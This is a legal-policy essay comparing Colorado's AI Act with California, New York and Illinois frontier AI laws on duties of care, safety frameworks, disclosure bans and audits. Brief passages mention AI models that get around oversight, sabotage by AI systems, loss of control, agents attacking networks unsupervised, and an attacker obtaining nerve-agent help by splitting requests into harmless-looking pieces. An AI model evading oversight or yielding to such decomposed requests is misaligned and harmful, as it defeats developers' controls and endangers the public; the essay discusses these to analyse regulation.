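It is harder to say how the Colorado laws apply to the AI company. The Colorado AI Act put its main duties on the developer of a high-risk system, which most naturally means the finished tool. The ADMT Act addresses suppliers more directly. It counts a company as a developer if the company makes a component that it designed, marketed or contracted for use in a covered system, but not if someone builds the component into such a system without the company's actual knowledge. This definition would probably exclude an AI company that sells general access to thousands of businesses, but it would probably include one that signed a contract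 to supply a model for ranking job applicants. Even then, the act's rules on documents and fault refer to the developer's own covered system, so a court would have to decide how they apply to a company that makes only a component.

Suppose a man with his own account uses the same model to get expert help in making a nerve agent, and kills 60 people with it. The Colorado laws do not apply, since no one has made a consequential decision about a consumer. Under the frontier laws, once all their provisions are in force, only the AI company has duties. It should already have published a framework and a report on the model, and it must report the attack to all three states. The company violates these laws only if it fails to publish or report what they require, does not follow its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about the risk.

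The law still covers the event even though the attacker chose to cause it, because the developer's work need only have materially contributed to the deaths. New York's original act protected developers more. It counted harm by an "intervening human actor" only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the amended act no longer has the "probable consequence" and "substantial factor" language. The amendment removed a real obstacle to applying the act, because a developer could have argued that mass poisoning is never the probable consequence of selling a chatbot.

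New York preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. This is the closest the frontier laws come to Colorado's division of fault, but it includes no rule for dividing fault. The frontier laws do not need such a rule themselves, since they penalize a single company and do not compensate victims. Victims would have to sue under other law, which all three acts leave in place.

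The frontier laws have a weakness when the attacker has no account and instead steals the software firm's login for the model. The firm may be the first to notice, from a strange bill or a log full of questions about chemistry, but these laws don't require it to tell anyone. It may use the channels that the states must create for reports from the public, though the AI company's own deadline starts only when the AI company learns what happened. Colorado's scheme would have provided for a report from the firm.

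A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its model may have to report it to the state, but the frontier laws also do not require it to warn the software firm or any other customer. The incident reports it files are exempt from public records laws, so customers may not learn of the flaw from those either.

### Does the danger lie in the model or in its use?

California's legislature found that the law should track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That would explain why SB 53 exempts small deployers, but not why it also leaves out a bank or an oil company that runs a frontier model. A better defense of omitting deployers is that a dangerous capability is a property of the model, while discrimination depends on the context of use.

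The Denver case supports the part about discrimination. If the recruiters had read all 600 applications and ignored the ranking, the tool might not have affected who advanced. The software firm could not have calculated the 15 and 5 percent figures without the employer's records, so a law that regulated only the firm would have missed much of the problem.

A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent has that capability whether a hospital, a school or a criminal is using it. A hospital group has neither the chemists to test for the capability nor the access to remove it, and an attacker would ignore any duty that the law placed on deployers. Requiring one developer to find and control the capability is more efficient than asking 10,000 customers to do so separately. This argument is convincing for a model that customers reach only through the developer's own servers.

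This reasoning is less convincing for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, withdraw those copies, or stop someone from training the safeguards away. The frontier laws do not exempt such models, and publishing the weights is clearly deployment, since it makes the model available for copying and modification. One can reply that the developer should bear the duty because release is the last point at which anyone can control the model, and because someone who downloads it to make a weapon will not comply with reporting requirements.

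That reply holds for the attacker, but not for the many lawful businesses between the attacker and the developer. The frontier laws impose no duties on a cloud company that runs an open model for paying customers, even though it can monitor those customers for misuse and close their accounts. If the developer is a foreign company with no U.S. office, the cloud company may also be the only business in the chain that a state attorney general can easily sue.

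Fine-tuning by other companies is a harder problem. Suppose a developer trains an open model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a biotechnology company then trains it further on unpublished virus research with another 3 × 10^24 operations, about 3 percent of the threshold. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so the company is probably not one. Illinois omits the words about the person's own use, but the most likely reading is the same. One could argue otherwise, because all three laws count the original training run when they measure the model. On that reading, even light fine-tuning of a frontier model could make a company a frontier developer, which the legislatures are unlikely to have intended.

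Colorado's 2024 rule would have handled this case better. A version adapted to catastrophic risk would make the biotechnology company a developer if its deliberate change created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of catastrophe, however little computing power it used. The drawback is that thousands of companies and hobbyists fine-tune models, and few could say with confidence whether they had created such a risk. A narrower version, limited to businesses that train models on hazardous biological or chemical data, would cover the serious cases but not a firm that adapts a model to rank job applications.

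A law can also require the original developer to anticipate what others will do, as New York's original act did. The developer's testing procedure had to examine whether people could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software, or use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The current laws require a framework to address capability thresholds and safeguards but do not mention changes by outsiders, though a careful developer will test for them anyway. For an open model, the original testing requirement is probably the most useful of the lost provisions, because the developer can do the testing before release, when it can still change its plans.

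The original act also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The computing had to cost more than $5 million, and the duties still fell only on companies that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. The act would therefore have covered such a company's smaller, cheaper models, but not a newcomer that copied them. Under the current laws, a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, whoever makes it.

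The argument for leaving deployers out of the frontier laws is weakest for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The danger from an agent depends partly on the customer, who decides what it may access, which passwords it has and whether anyone watches it. The frontier laws' definition of catastrophic risk also depends partly on these choices, because it covers cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision. If the hospital group gave an agent full access to its network and left it running over a weekend, the group would have decided how much supervision there was.

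There are good reasons to give the developer the main responsibility. It has the most influence over whether an agent will attack a computer network when it gets the chance, because it can train the model to refuse, watch the traffic that passes through its servers and suspend a customer. The customer also remains subject to ordinary law on negligence and computer crime, which the frontier laws do not displace. But these reasons do not justify leaving the customer with no responsibility under the frontier laws, because the developer often cannot tell what an agent is connected to, and ordinary law usually takes effect only after someone has suffered harm.

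Modest duties would fill most of this gap without bringing back Colorado's whole structure. A state could require businesses that host frontier models, or run agents with access to critical systems, to report serious incidents to the developer and the state and to follow the developer's published restrictions on use. SB 53 already requires developers to publish any generally applicable restrictions, but leaves enforcement to the developers' contracts. The state could also require developers to warn known customers of serious flaws, as Colorado would have required for discrimination.

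The states' first reviews may not consider this. California's Department of Technology must report by January 1, 2027, and its task is to recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It could suggest including companies that do heavy fine-tuning, but its assignment doesn't cover duties for hosts or for customers who run agents. The agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend any change to their states' acts, in reports due from 2028 and 2029.

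## The duty of reasonable care

The Colorado AI Act would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care, and two early frontier bills had comparable duties. The laws that followed those bills, California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, have no such duty. Both require a large developer to follow the safety framework it wrote for itself, but neither requires that framework to be adequate. People injured by a model can still sue for negligence under ordinary tort law.

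### What counts as reasonable care

Reasonable care is the usual standard in the law of negligence, under which someone who carelessly injures another person must pay for the harm. Choi (2024) describes it in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* as what a reasonably prudent person would have done. Everyone who does similar work must meet the same standard. A developer could not excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a common safety test, but it would not have to adopt new research that few others used yet.

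The risk must have been foreseeable, but the company need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. If a developer should have expected its model to help someone make a chemical weapon, it is no defense that the developer failed to predict which chemical would be used or which city would be attacked.

In an ordinary lawsuit, a jury usually decides after the injury whether the company was careful enough. Jurors can consider what the rest of the industry does, but an entire industry can be careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) and *Operational Agency* (2026), two papers on the legal responsibility of AI developers, both refer to a well-known 1932 tugboat case. Radio receivers that could pick up weather warnings were available, and the court expected tugboat operators to use them regardless of industry custom.

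### Colorado's duties for developers and deployers

The text that the Colorado General Assembly adopted would have required developers of high-risk systems to "use reasonable care" to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would have had the same duty in the same words, except that the developer's duty covered only risks "arising from the intended and contracted uses" of the system. A company that met the act's more specific requirements would have had a rebuttable presumption in its favor.

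Reasonable care is fairly easy to describe in the Denver example. Before selling the ranking tool, the software firm could have compared its scores for men and women with similar qualifications. The hospital group could have counted how many men and how many women reached the top 60. Either check would have cost little and would probably have revealed the problem.

If the firm had sold the tool only for scheduling shifts, its duty of care would not have covered ranking applicants, but the hospital group's duty still would have. This narrower duty for developers makes sense when a deployer also owes care to the same people. But a duty limited to intended and contracted uses would make little sense for weapons. It would leave out the main danger, because no AI company intends its model to help with nerve agents or signs a contract for that purpose.

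Colorado's duty would also have gone further than ordinary negligence law. Courts often reject negligence claims over purely financial losses, as Choi notes, and a lost job offer is normally such a loss. Negligence also requires an injury, but Colorado's duty, as worded, did not depend on actual discrimination, so the attorney general could in principle have sued a careless company before its tool had harmed anyone.

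### Care in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care in several ways. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol that satisfied its "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against such harm. It would also have had to take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable to it.

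The bill told courts what to consider when they judged a developer's care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk

These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive," so the best protocol in the industry would have been good evidence of care but not conclusive proof of it, much as in the tugboat case.

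SB 1047 also separately barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Unlike the duty of care, this ban depended on how dangerous the model was rather than on what the developer did, so a developer that took every sensible precaution would still have had to keep an unreasonably dangerous model off the market.

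New York's legislature took a similar approach without using the words "reasonable care." The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. It also prohibited deployment "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." The harm had to involve death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The safeguards requirement survives in a 2026 bill in the Minnesota Legislature, which uses the same words.

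The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists New York's ban under "Strict Liability," which normally means liability regardless of how careful a company has been. The label is partly right, because good intentions and hard work would not have excused a developer for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. But a court would still have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and that judgment is much closer to negligence than to a rule making developers liable for every harm their models cause.

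Both frontier bills could have taken their duty from negligence law rather than from Colorado. The final text of SB 1047 came after Colorado's act, so borrowing is possible. But it referred to "the developer's duty" as though one already existed, and under negligence law one did. Colorado's drafters could draw on the same law.

### What remained after the rewrites

SB 53 has neither the duty nor the ban. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for the July hearing, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. The enacted text, in AGORA's copy, mentions care only in the legislature's findings. One is a warning about catastrophic risks from AI developed without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution," and another is the sentence about "due care" that New York later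 copied. Findings give a legislature's reasons for acting and can help a court interpret an unclear provision. They do not oblige a company to do anything, and SB 53 has no penalty for ignoring them.

Two parts of the old standard remain in SB 53's operative text. The definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable" risks, as Colorado's duty did, and a false statement about risk is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A court may therefore have to decide whether a developer's statements about its safeguards were reasonable, but SB 53 does not require the safeguards themselves to be reasonable.

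New York reached the same result through negotiation. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul first proposed a near copy of SB 53. Legislators restored the 72-hour reporting deadline and secured two changes to the framework, which must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. They did not restore the ban on releasing unsafe models. The amended act from the New York State Senate requires a fuller explanation than California's law, but a developer could satisfy this requirement by describing a poor safeguard in great detail.

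In her approval message, Governor Hochul justified the rewrite by objecting that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Berman and Oberfield also report that technology companies had lobbied hard for a milder law.

### The argument for removing the duty

No single document makes the whole case for removal, but the public record and the legal scholarship contain the parts of a reasonable argument:

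- Nobody has settled what a careful frontier developer does.
- A court would therefore have to invent the standard after a disaster, when everyone knew what had gone wrong.
- Evidence about catastrophic risk is still limited, so a legislature that demands precautions now may demand the wrong ones.
- For the time being, the state should make developers disclose their precautions and keep to them, and use what it learns to write stricter rules later.

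The lack of a settled standard is a difficulty. Choi, who favors negligence liability for AI developers, says that reasonableness works less well where experts are deeply divided, and that decades of attempts to define reasonable software development have failed. The NIST AI RMF acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on AI policy, cites the same uncertainty as a reason lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software.

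Catastrophic risk makes the difficulty worse, because one common way to judge a precaution is to compare its cost with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by nine-tenths. If the chance was 1 in 100, the safeguard prevents an expected $9 million in damage and is worth buying. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, it prevents an expected $9,000 and is not. An employer in Denver can look at who got an interview, but a frontier AI developer has no past disasters to count, so sensible people could disagree that widely about the chance.

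But the field is more settled than this suggests. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that an accepted standard already exists, which includes thorough records of safety testing and a plan to halt development of an unacceptably risky system, even though many companies do not seem to follow it. California's legislature called published safety frameworks an industry best practice. Choi also notes that courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and suggests that this rule may suit AI developers better while their methods are changing. Under that rule, a court could accept several schools of thought and still condemn something that no competent developer would do.

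To illustrate the worry about hindsight, suppose a developer tests its model with 500 direct questions about nerve agents, and the model refuses them all. After release, an attacker gets the same information by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces, then uses it to kill 60 people. A jury that has just heard about the deaths may find it obvious that the developer should have tested for this method, even though that may have been unclear before the attack.

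Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the threat of liability will also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Part of the reason, according to *Operational Agency*, is that a company's own safety reports are admissible to prove what it knew or could foresee. This is a serious problem for a law like SB 53, which depends on developers to look for dangers and report them.

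Even so, the risk of hindsight bias is a poor reason to remove the duty from these statutes. People can still bring ordinary negligence suits after a harm, but the states gave up a duty they could have enforced beforehand. Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act let the attorney general seek an injunction, so a judge could have examined a developer's precautions before anyone knew how the release would turn out.

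The last premise concerns what the Assembly committee called the "evidence dilemma": early precautions may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The committee said Newsom had stressed this dilemma when he vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did object to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities," but he never used the committee's phrase or mentioned reasonable care. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe consequences. His main objection was to which models the bill covered.

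Limited evidence is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against a duty of care. A rule requiring one particular test could be out of date within a year, but reasonable care depends on what developers know at the time and becomes more demanding as they learn more. Limited evidence is also a stronger argument against the ban on deployment than against the duty of care, because the ban could have kept a valuable model off the market over a danger nobody could yet measure.

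### When a company sets its own standard

The main objection to the current laws is that a company can choose a weak standard and meet it. Suppose a large developer publishes a framework under which it will ask each new model 20 questions about chemical weapons and release the model if it refuses 15 of them. The developer runs the test, gets 15 refusals and reports the result accurately. The model then helps an attacker kill 60 people. If the developer also reports the attack on time, it has probably complied with SB 53. If the attack had killed 100 people, New York's attorney general could have argued under the original RAISE Act that the safeguards were inadequate and that the developer should not have released the model. The attorney general could also have sued before the attack if the model already posed an unreasonable risk of harm on that scale.

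*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this point while the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's signature. It argued that the New York bill's duties would provide "recourse against companies that fail to protect the public." The current laws also penalize ambitious frameworks to some extent, because a developer that promises more has more promises it could break.

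Having to publish a weak framework does put some pressure on a company. Rival companies, researchers and journalists could point out that 15 refusals out of 20 is a terrible result, and business customers might choose another company. This pressure will work best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, which are probably not the ones that most need a legal duty.

The argument for removal justifies caution about the ban, but it doesn't justify having no minimum standard. A legislature could have let the attorney general act against a developer whose precautions fell far below those of companies with similar models. That comparison was already one of the considerations in SB 1047. Such a rule would cover the developer with the 20 questions without requiring a judge to settle every scientific dispute. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if they all became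 careless, a standard based on their practices would drop too.

### What ordinary negligence law still does

SB 53 contains a savings clause, a provision that preserves other law. The act's duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law," and they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." A developer therefore cannot defeat a negligence suit just by proving compliance with SB 53. SB 1047 and both versions of the RAISE Act have nearly identical clauses.

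An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that every company already owes a general duty of care to the people its activities foreseeably put at risk. A frontier developer may have to pay damages if it carelessly develops, stores or releases a model that causes physical harm or property damage. Because the duty does not depend on computing power or revenue, it can apply to companies that the frontier laws leave out, such as a biotechnology company that fine-tunes an open model on virus research.

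If the families of the 60 people sued the developer, they would have to show that it was careless, that the deaths would not have happened otherwise, and that the connection was close enough to hold it responsible. The developer could answer that better safeguards would not have stopped this attacker, or that the attacker's crime was unforeseeable. Courts have sometimes treated malicious users as foreseeable, according to Choi, but the developer would have a stronger defense if someone else had retrained the model and substantially changed its behavior. A federal law that protects online services from suits over users' content may not help the developer, because the model itself produced the instructions.

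SB 53 could make the families' case easier. The published framework would show which dangers the developer had recognized, and the developer must keep for five years anything it redacted. If the developer broke its own rules, the families could offer that as evidence of carelessness. If it followed them, the families could argue that asking 20 questions was never a reasonable test. Ramakrishnan would have courts go further when a model's own behavior closely resembles a serious crime, letting a jury hear the case even if the victims had no other evidence of what the developer did wrong.

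Courts have only recently begun to apply these rules to general-purpose models. Many of the first suits concern suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged, and they may gradually clarify what a careful developer does. These suits will be an imperfect guide to weapons and cyberattacks, where the warning signs and precautions differ.

Negligence law also doesn't let anyone sue over a risk alone, and better precedents cannot change that. Choi compares this to a driver who runs a red light and hits no one. The police can ticket the driver, but the frontier laws provide no equivalent for a developer that releases a dangerous model after careless testing if no harm results.

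A developer's ability to pay also limits how well liability deters harm. A developer can be "large" with revenue just above $500 million a year, while a catastrophe can cost several billion. Once damages would bankrupt the company, a bigger disaster costs it nothing more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for private lawsuits against AI developers, but concludes that government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to check developers' precautions in advance.

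## Required risk-management programs

The frontier laws impose no duty of care, so they rely mainly on each large developer's frontier AI framework. The Colorado AI Act also required a written risk-management program, but from the companies that used high-risk systems. Colorado's attorney general could have challenged a company's program as unreasonable. Under the frontier laws, a developer writes its own rules and breaks the law if it fails to follow them or misleads people about them.

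### Colorado's program and impact assessments

The text that the Colorado General Assembly adopted in 2024 would have required a deployer to run a risk-management program for its high-risk systems. Under that text, the program had to specify the principles, processes and personnel that the deployer used to identify, document and reduce known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The deployer had to review and update the program regularly for as long as it used the systems, and one program could cover several systems.

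The program also had to be reasonable in light of four considerations:

- a recognized risk-management standard, such as the NIST AI RMF, or one that the attorney general had designated
- the deployer's size and complexity
- the nature and scope of its systems, including their intended uses
- the sensitivity and volume of the data it processed

A hospital group with 8,000 employees would therefore have needed a more thorough program than a clinic with 60. If the Denver group's program had been a single page that promised fairness but named nobody responsible for it, the attorney general could have called the program unreasonable, even if the group had followed it fully.

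The program described a company's general methods, and an impact assessment applied them to a particular system. The deployer, or a contractor, had to complete one every year and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. As far as the deployer reasonably could, it had to cover:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, context and benefits
- any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about it
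- the types of data that went into the system, the outputs that came out, and any data the deployer had used to customize it
- the measures of performance the deployer used, and the system's known limitations
- what the deployer told consumers about the system
- how the deployer monitored the system after putting it into use

After a modification, the deployer also had to disclose how far its use of the system had departed from the uses the developer intended. Separately, it had to check every year that each system was not causing discrimination.

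These requirements were somewhat lenient. A company's assessment for another law counted if it was reasonably similar to the one required here, and no independent party had to review the work. But the attorney general could have made rules on what programs and assessments must contain, and could have demanded to see them.

### The ten topics of a frontier AI framework

The rules for frameworks in SB 53 are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

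1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework
2. setting capability thresholds and testing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those tests
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
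6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that all this happens
10. managing the risks of its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The second, third and fourth topics are the core of the framework. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can help someone with a chemistry degree make a nerve agent. The developer tests a new model and finds that it can, so it trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter to block them. Before release, a committee checks whether people can still get the information from the model. SB 53 requires the developer to describe each of these steps but lets it choose the threshold, the test, the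 safeguards and the committee members.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and to document their response, according to amendments described in the California State Assembly's 2025 committee analysis. The final law requires developers to summarize their risk assessments and the results in the report that accompanies a new model. An honest summary would normally reveal that a model had crossed a threshold, but the law no longer explicitly requires that disclosure.

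The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section does not require advance notice, so a developer could apparently relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change three weeks later. Outsiders can compare successive versions to look for changes a company did not announce. *Silent Revision* (2026) is about measuring such changes.

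| | Colorado's program for deployers | Frontier AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Companies using high-risk systems, except some small ones | Large frontier developers |
| Standard it must meet | Reasonable, considering recognized standards and the company's circumstances | Covers the ten topics |
| What the company assesses | A system in a particular use | What a model can do, and whether safeguards work |
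| Who can read it | The attorney general, on request | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Timing of assessments | Yearly, and within 90 days after a substantial modification | Before or at release, under the developer's own procedure |
| What counts as a breach | A missing, unreasonable or unused program, or a missing impact assessment | A missing or incomplete framework, failure to follow it, or a misleading statement about it |

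### Private programs and public frameworks

Under Colorado's law, the public would have seen little of a company's risk-management program. Deployers would have had to post a summary of their high-risk systems and how they managed the risks, and developers would have had to post a similar summary. Only the attorney general would have received the program, the impact assessments and their supporting records, and companies would have had up to 90 days to deliver them. Those documents would have been exempt from the state's open records law.

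The frontier laws partly make up for their weaker standards by requiring more public disclosure. An attorney general who can reject a poor program can do so without the program being public. But California's attorney general cannot reject a framework for being too weak, so most of the pressure to improve it must come from outsiders, who need to be able to read it.

Colorado was stricter about keeping records. Deployers had to keep every impact assessment, and all records concerning it, for at least three years after they last used the system. SB 53's section on frameworks requires developers to keep only the information they redact from published documents. If a model contributed to a disaster, investigators would want the original test results, including any the developer left out of its summary, but the developer could delete those results without breaking this section.

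### Assessing a use or assessing a model

In Colorado, two employers using the same ranking tool would have needed separate impact assessments, because the tool might be fair to one employer's applicants and unfair to the other's. A frontier developer assesses the model once, for what anyone could use it to do. This suits weapons risks much better, since someone planning a poisoning will not disclose the intended use.

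The timing of the required assessment also fits better in the frontier laws. Colorado's rule would have let a company run a modified system for up to 90 days before completing a new assessment. In that time, a hospital group might wrongly reject some applicants, but it could reopen their applications later. The frontier laws require a developer to publish its report, including a summary of catastrophic risks, before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

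The developer has considerable control over what "substantially modified" means because it explains in its own framework how it decides. Suppose it trains a released model on chemistry for six more weeks and keeps the old name. If its framework treats only renamed models as substantially modified, it might not publish a new report. A court could hold that the statute's words have an ordinary meaning that a company cannot redefine. Colorado avoided this problem by defining a substantial modification in its act.

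### "Approaches" and "handles"

The New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act requires a developer to describe in detail how it "handles" the ten topics, while the California and Illinois laws require only a description of how it "approaches" them, a difference that could decide a close case.

On the fifth topic, third parties, the sentence "We consult outside experts where appropriate" arguably describes how a company approaches outside testing. But it does not describe in detail how the company handles that testing, which would require explaining who the experts are, when they see the model and how much access they get. New York penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document," so the same sentence might satisfy California's law but not New York's. A developer will probably prefer to publish one framework for all three states, in which case New York's wording could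 set the level of detail for everyone from January 2027.

New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules under the act, including further publication requirements. The office could use this power to specify how much detail is enough. California's section on frameworks gives no agency a similar power.

A second difference is who sets the schedule for a developer's confidential summaries of risk from internal use of its models. All three states expect these summaries every three months unless the developer has another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer specifies that schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must agree to it. A company that wanted to report once a year would therefore need permission in New York or Illinois, whereas California would have to argue that the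 schedule was unreasonable.

None of the laws specifies in much detail what these summaries must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have little guidance on this, even though they increasingly use their best models internally to automate AI research. It proposes that developers report these models' capabilities, how the company uses them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. A summary that covered only capabilities would show the state how dangerous a model might be, but not whether anyone was overseeing it.

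### How the bans on misleading statements work

California's SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. New York and Illinois have the same bans. All three states exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

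The second ban is useful because of how it combines with the reporting duty. On its own it would add little, because a large developer must already comply with its framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask a model 500 test questions about chemical weapons and to have an outside laboratory repeat the test. As the release date approaches, the company asks only 200 questions and skips the laboratory, breaking its framework without anyone outside the company knowing.

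The company must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps it took to follow the framework. If it admits the shortcut, it gives the attorney general evidence for a case. If it claims to have followed the framework, it commits a second violation, which any employee who knows the truth can expose. If it leaves out the laboratory, the report lacks a required item. Without the reporting duty, the company could have kept quiet, and without the ban on false statements, it could have lied in the report at little extra legal risk under the act.

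The Colorado AI Act had no comparable ban. One was less necessary because the attorney general could demand the deployer's records and judge the program directly, regardless of the deployer's public statements about it.

The bans are not limited to the framework or other formal documents, so they could apply to a blog post or an interview in which an executive misstates what a model can do. They also cover frontier developers too small to need a framework, although New York's penalty clause mentions only large ones. They cannot apply to a statement too vague to be false, such as "we take these risks very seriously", which contains almost nothing that a court could check.

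Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is largely right about California. Outsiders can use a public report to find contradictions between a company's framework and what the company admits it did, but they cannot tell from the report whether the company ran the tests.

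### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that will require outside audits. Its act requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the section on frameworks, reports and misleading statements. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

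The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. These rules would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer. They do not clearly exclude a firm that also sells the developer safety advice, because the act does not define "financial interest". They also do not remove an auditor's ordinary wish to be hired again the next year.

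The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer may make auditors work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
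- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework
- the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest they had
- the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can request access to the report, also subject to redactions. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to have the audit done among the violations that can lead to a penalty, and suggests that developers hold a trial audit before the law requires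 one.

The audit would reveal that a company had asked 200 questions after promising 500. But if a developer's framework required only 20 questions and accepted 15 refusals, the auditor could accurately report full compliance when the developer asked 20 questions, counted 15 refusals and released the model as planned. The act calls for recommendations on how the developer can comply better with its framework, but does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework is any good.

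Even so, the audit may make frameworks more precise. An auditor that must explain its methods will struggle to describe how it confirmed that a company did "appropriate testing," so it may press the company for something it can check. But a lenient auditor could accept any testing as appropriate. The outcome will depend on the professional standards that auditors develop, which barely exist for frontier AI.

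California has started to move in the same direction. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws on auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of government-approved verification organizations, with approval criteria due in May 2027. AB 1405 creates a mandatory registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on these laws and to recommend by mid-November whether independent verification should be mandatory. The first Illinois audits will probably take place before California's registry opens, so Illinois cannot rely on it to identify qualified auditors.

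### What the frameworks looked like in 2026

Large developers have published frameworks, and the main ones broadly cover the subjects SB 53 lists. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework specifically for the law. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control over them. It sets out capability tiers for each risk and the safeguards for each tier, and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of this grew out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy it has had since 2023.

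The statute does not settle whether a company with both a compliance framework and a voluntary policy can be held to both. The company could put cautious promises in the framework and more ambitious ones in the policy, then argue that only the framework is enforceable. An attorney general could reply that the voluntary policy is also a framework, since New York and Illinois define a framework broadly as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Even if that argument failed, a company that misdescribed its voluntary policy could be making a misleading statement about how it manages such risks.

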